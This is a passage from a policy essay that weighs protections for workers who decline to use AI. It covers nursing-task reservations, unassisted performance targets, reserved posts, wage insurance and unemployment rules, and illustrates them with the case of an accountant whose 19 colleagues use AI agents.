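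Other measures reserve tasks for people. A 2026 Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and discharge decisions. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. Such rules keep work available for people who do it unaided. Patients get worse care if AI would have done the task better, and employers pay more if AI would have been cheaper. A ban on AI performing a task may also let nurses use AI for help, in which case those who decline it would still be slower.

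### Unassisted targets and reserved posts

A law or contract could require employers to base minimum targets on what a competent person can do without AI. An employer could still pay more for extra output, but couldn't dismiss someone who met the unassisted target. The accountant's minimum would be 25 accounts a month, and colleagues who completed 40 could earn more. California's warehouse law is a partial model. Since 2022 it has required large warehouse operators to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that stop them from taking breaks or using the toilet.

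This protection would cover some indirect pressure, because it limits how much a rival's speed can count against someone. By Erler's reasoning, it would also sacrifice legitimate productivity gains. The best reply to this objection is that the employer keeps those gains from everyone who uses AI, and that paying per account would reduce what it loses on those who don't.

The harder problem is measuring unaided performance. METR already struggles to find programmers willing to work without AI, and in ten years nobody may know what a competent accountant can do without it. An employer could also avoid the rule by not hiring anyone who seems likely to refuse AI.

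Employers could instead reserve posts for unaided people. German employers with at least 20 staff must fill 5% of their posts with severely disabled people or pay a monthly levy. Those employers can check an official certificate of disability, but anyone could claim to avoid AI to get a reserved post, then use it at home. Other people might also see the posts as charity, even when the applicants were honest.

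Reserved contests work better because organisers can watch the participants and the point is to win unaided. Powerlifting has separate competitions for lifters with and without supportive suits. Some customers also want work done by people, and in 2025 the Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text wasn't generated by AI. These arrangements place little burden on other people, but they create only as many jobs as customers will pay for.

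### Compensation and income support

Erler would reserve something like disability benefits for people who can't use an enhancer safely. He compares them with people whose bones break easily, for whom commuting is dangerous. Society supports people with fragile bones without making everyone work from home, but someone who merely prefers to work from home has no claim to that support.

He also considers the objection that people who refuse a safe enhancer live in oppressive circumstances because they can't live by their own convictions. He replies that how much they lose depends partly on how plausible their convictions are, and he finds the case against all enhancement unpersuasive. A government that applied this test would have to judge its citizens' philosophies before paying them. It could avoid this by compensating people for lost income without asking why they lost it.

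US wage insurance for people who lost their jobs to imports did something similar. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. They didn't have to show that they couldn't have retrained in time. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Under the same terms, an accountant whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 a year would receive $8,000 a year and reach the limit after 15 months.

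Taxpayers might object that the accountant, unlike a factory worker displaced by imports, could have kept her job by using AI. This is a good reason not to replace her whole income. Temporarily covering half the loss leaves her with much of the cost of her choice but gives her time to find work that suits her.

A cheaper reform would protect unemployment benefits. Many US states deny them to people dismissed for misconduct, which can include deliberately breaking a reasonable workplace rule. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court held that South Carolina couldn't refuse benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who wouldn't work on Saturdays. A secular objector to AI has no such protection, but a state could provide it by declaring that refusing to use AI isn't misconduct.

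### One accountant among 19 colleagues with AI agents

Suppose the accountant's 19 colleagues all use AI agents and complete 40 accounts a month each, while she completes 25 by hand. Each account brings in $300. She prefers to work unaided, and has no religious objection or disability. Her firm now sets everyone a target of 40.

| Protection | What it would do for her | Who would bear the cost | How it could fail |
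|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in accountancy | Put her on equal terms with everyone | The firm and its clients, who would lose about $1 million of work a year | Secret use at home |
| Tax on AI | Little, unless it exceeded the roughly $4,500 a month each user adds | Users, employers and clients | Firms pay it and carry on |
| Collective refusal | Restore the old target if all 19 colleagues joined | Colleagues and the firm | One team breaks ranks |
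| 48-hour limit | Cap her catching-up at 30 accounts | People who want longer hours | Opt-outs |
| Neurorights and implant laws | Nothing, since nobody wants to alter her brain or body | Almost nobody | Does not apply |
| Contract clause against required AI use | Stop the firm from ordering her to use agents | The firm, and the union that has to win the clause | The target of 40 stays |
| Right to override AI | Let her reject an agent's work, but not ignore the agent | The firm | Targets leave no time to check |
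| Unassisted target | Let her keep her job at 25 accounts | The firm, up to $54,000 a year | The firm avoids hiring people like her |
| Reserved unaided post | Give her suitable work, if such a post existed | The firm or its clients | False claims to work unaided |
| Wage insurance | Replace part of her lost pay for a while | Taxpayers | The payments run out |

The extra accounts that her colleagues complete are worth $1 million, 19 times what the firm would lose by letting her work at her own speed.

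The contract clause and the unassisted target would help her most together. If she had only the clause, the firm could dismiss her for missing a target of 40, and if she had only the lower target, it could dismiss her for refusing an instruction to use the agents. Neither would help her much if she had to look for another job, because the next firm could still choose an applicant who completes 40 accounts a month.
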